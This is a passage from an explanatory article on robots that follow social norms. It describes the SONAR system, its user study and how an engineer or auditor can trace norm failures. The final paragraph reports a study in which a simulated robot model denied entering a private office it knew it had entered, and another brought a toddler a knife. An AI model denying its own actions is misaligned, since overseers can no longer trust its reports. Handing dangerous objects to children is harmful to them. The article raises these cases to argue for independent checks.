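4. A language model writes most of what the robot says.
5. Further rules set the volume, speed and tone of the robot's voice.

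Each obligation or prohibition has a condition, a type and a target. The norm for greeting someone looks like this:

(at a social distance and in a social situation and not yet greeted; obligation; greet the person)

The second step uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of two meters might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. This suits social norms because nobody can say exactly where a polite distance begins.

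SONAR is only a partial example of a separate reasoner working with a language model, because its language model, DialoGPT, writes sentences but doesn't describe the scene to the reasoner. A version built today could use a model that describes images to do this, which would probably improve recognition. But the norms the reasoner applied would then depend on what that model left out of its description.

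In the experiment, 25 people each talked to two versions of the robot. One used SONAR's norms, and the other used the same language model but simply replied to whatever people said. Participants carried out five tasks in an order that the robot didn't know. Success is the share of participants with whom the SONAR robot behaved as intended. Accuracy also accounts for the times it did so at the wrong moment.

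| What the participant did | What the robot should do | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeted the robot | Greet them and ask their name | 96% | 96% |
| Put on a captain's hat | Act as a subordinate and say "Sir" | 100% | 69% |
| Told it a secret | Reassure them | 72% | 68% |
| Paid attention to an object | Talk about that object | 52% | 26% |
| Said goodbye | Check that they are leaving, then say goodbye | 64% | 57% |
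| Average | | 77% | 63% |

The captain's hat caused 11 false alarms. The designers had written a rule that the robot should treat its partner as a captain if it saw a captain's hat, and it sometimes saw the hat lying on the table. Anyone who reads this rule can find the mistake and add that the person must be wearing the hat. The errors with objects are harder to fix because the robot often misjudged what people were looking at or failed to recognize the object, and neither problem is visible in the rules.

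Participants enjoyed talking to the SONAR robot more and found its behavior more appropriate. It did significantly better on 21 of 65 questions, where chance alone would produce about three. Participants were also more willing to follow its advice, but their ratings of trust itself did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract mentions greater trust.

The language model can't explain this advantage, because both versions used the same one. The advantage also can't be attributed to the written norms alone, because the SONAR robot also looked where people looked, started conversations and made more expressive movements. Several participants mentioned how active it was. Isolating the effect of the norms would require a third robot that was just as lively but didn't follow them. Human correction didn't contribute, since nobody corrected the robot during the conversations.

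The reasoner added little delay. The SONAR robot took 1.87 seconds to respond on average, compared with 1.53 for the simpler version, though it was occasionally much slower. Some participants left before the robot had finished saying goodbye.

### What a readable list of norms leaves hidden

Suppose the manager has limited the tea norm to Mr. Hall, but the robot still refuses to bring Mrs. Lind her tea. The list of norms looks correct, so the fault must be elsewhere. If a separate reasoner applies the norms, the manager can see in its log that the tea norm took effect because the robot had identified the speaker as Mr. Hall. She then knows that the robot confused the two residents, but not why it did.

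With the norms in the prompt, the model might have made the same mistake, or it might have treated what is bad for Mr. Hall as bad for Mrs. Lind too. Sermanet and colleagues had their model cite a rule for each verdict, which helps a reviewer, but the cited rule may not be what caused the verdict.

An engineer can narrow down the fault by replacing one part at a time. If the robot brings the tea after someone enters the correct name by hand, recognition was the problem. If it still refuses, the engineer can keep the norms and try another model, since the same norms may work differently in different models. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the home should still repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

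Even a perfect reasoner can reach the wrong conclusion if its inputs are wrong. The greeting norm has three conditions. If the robot recognizes each one correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time (0.95³). More precise norms usually have more conditions, so a robot can apply them less reliably even if they fit the context better.

The meaning of a written norm can also change while its wording stays the same. SONAR has a learning method that adjusts what counts as a "medium" distance to match the distances that people keep. The researchers tested this method in simulation but did not use it in the conversations. An auditor would need the current numbers as well as the rule, but these are easy to read because each such term is defined by four numbers. The language model's words are much harder to audit. SONAR can make the robot say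 "Sir," but its norms don't check whether the rest of the sentence is insulting or false.

A model's report about the scene may also be dishonest. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But a reasoner that relied on such a denial would find no violation, however well the norm about private rooms was written. To detect one, the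 care home would need a separate record, such as one from a door sensor.
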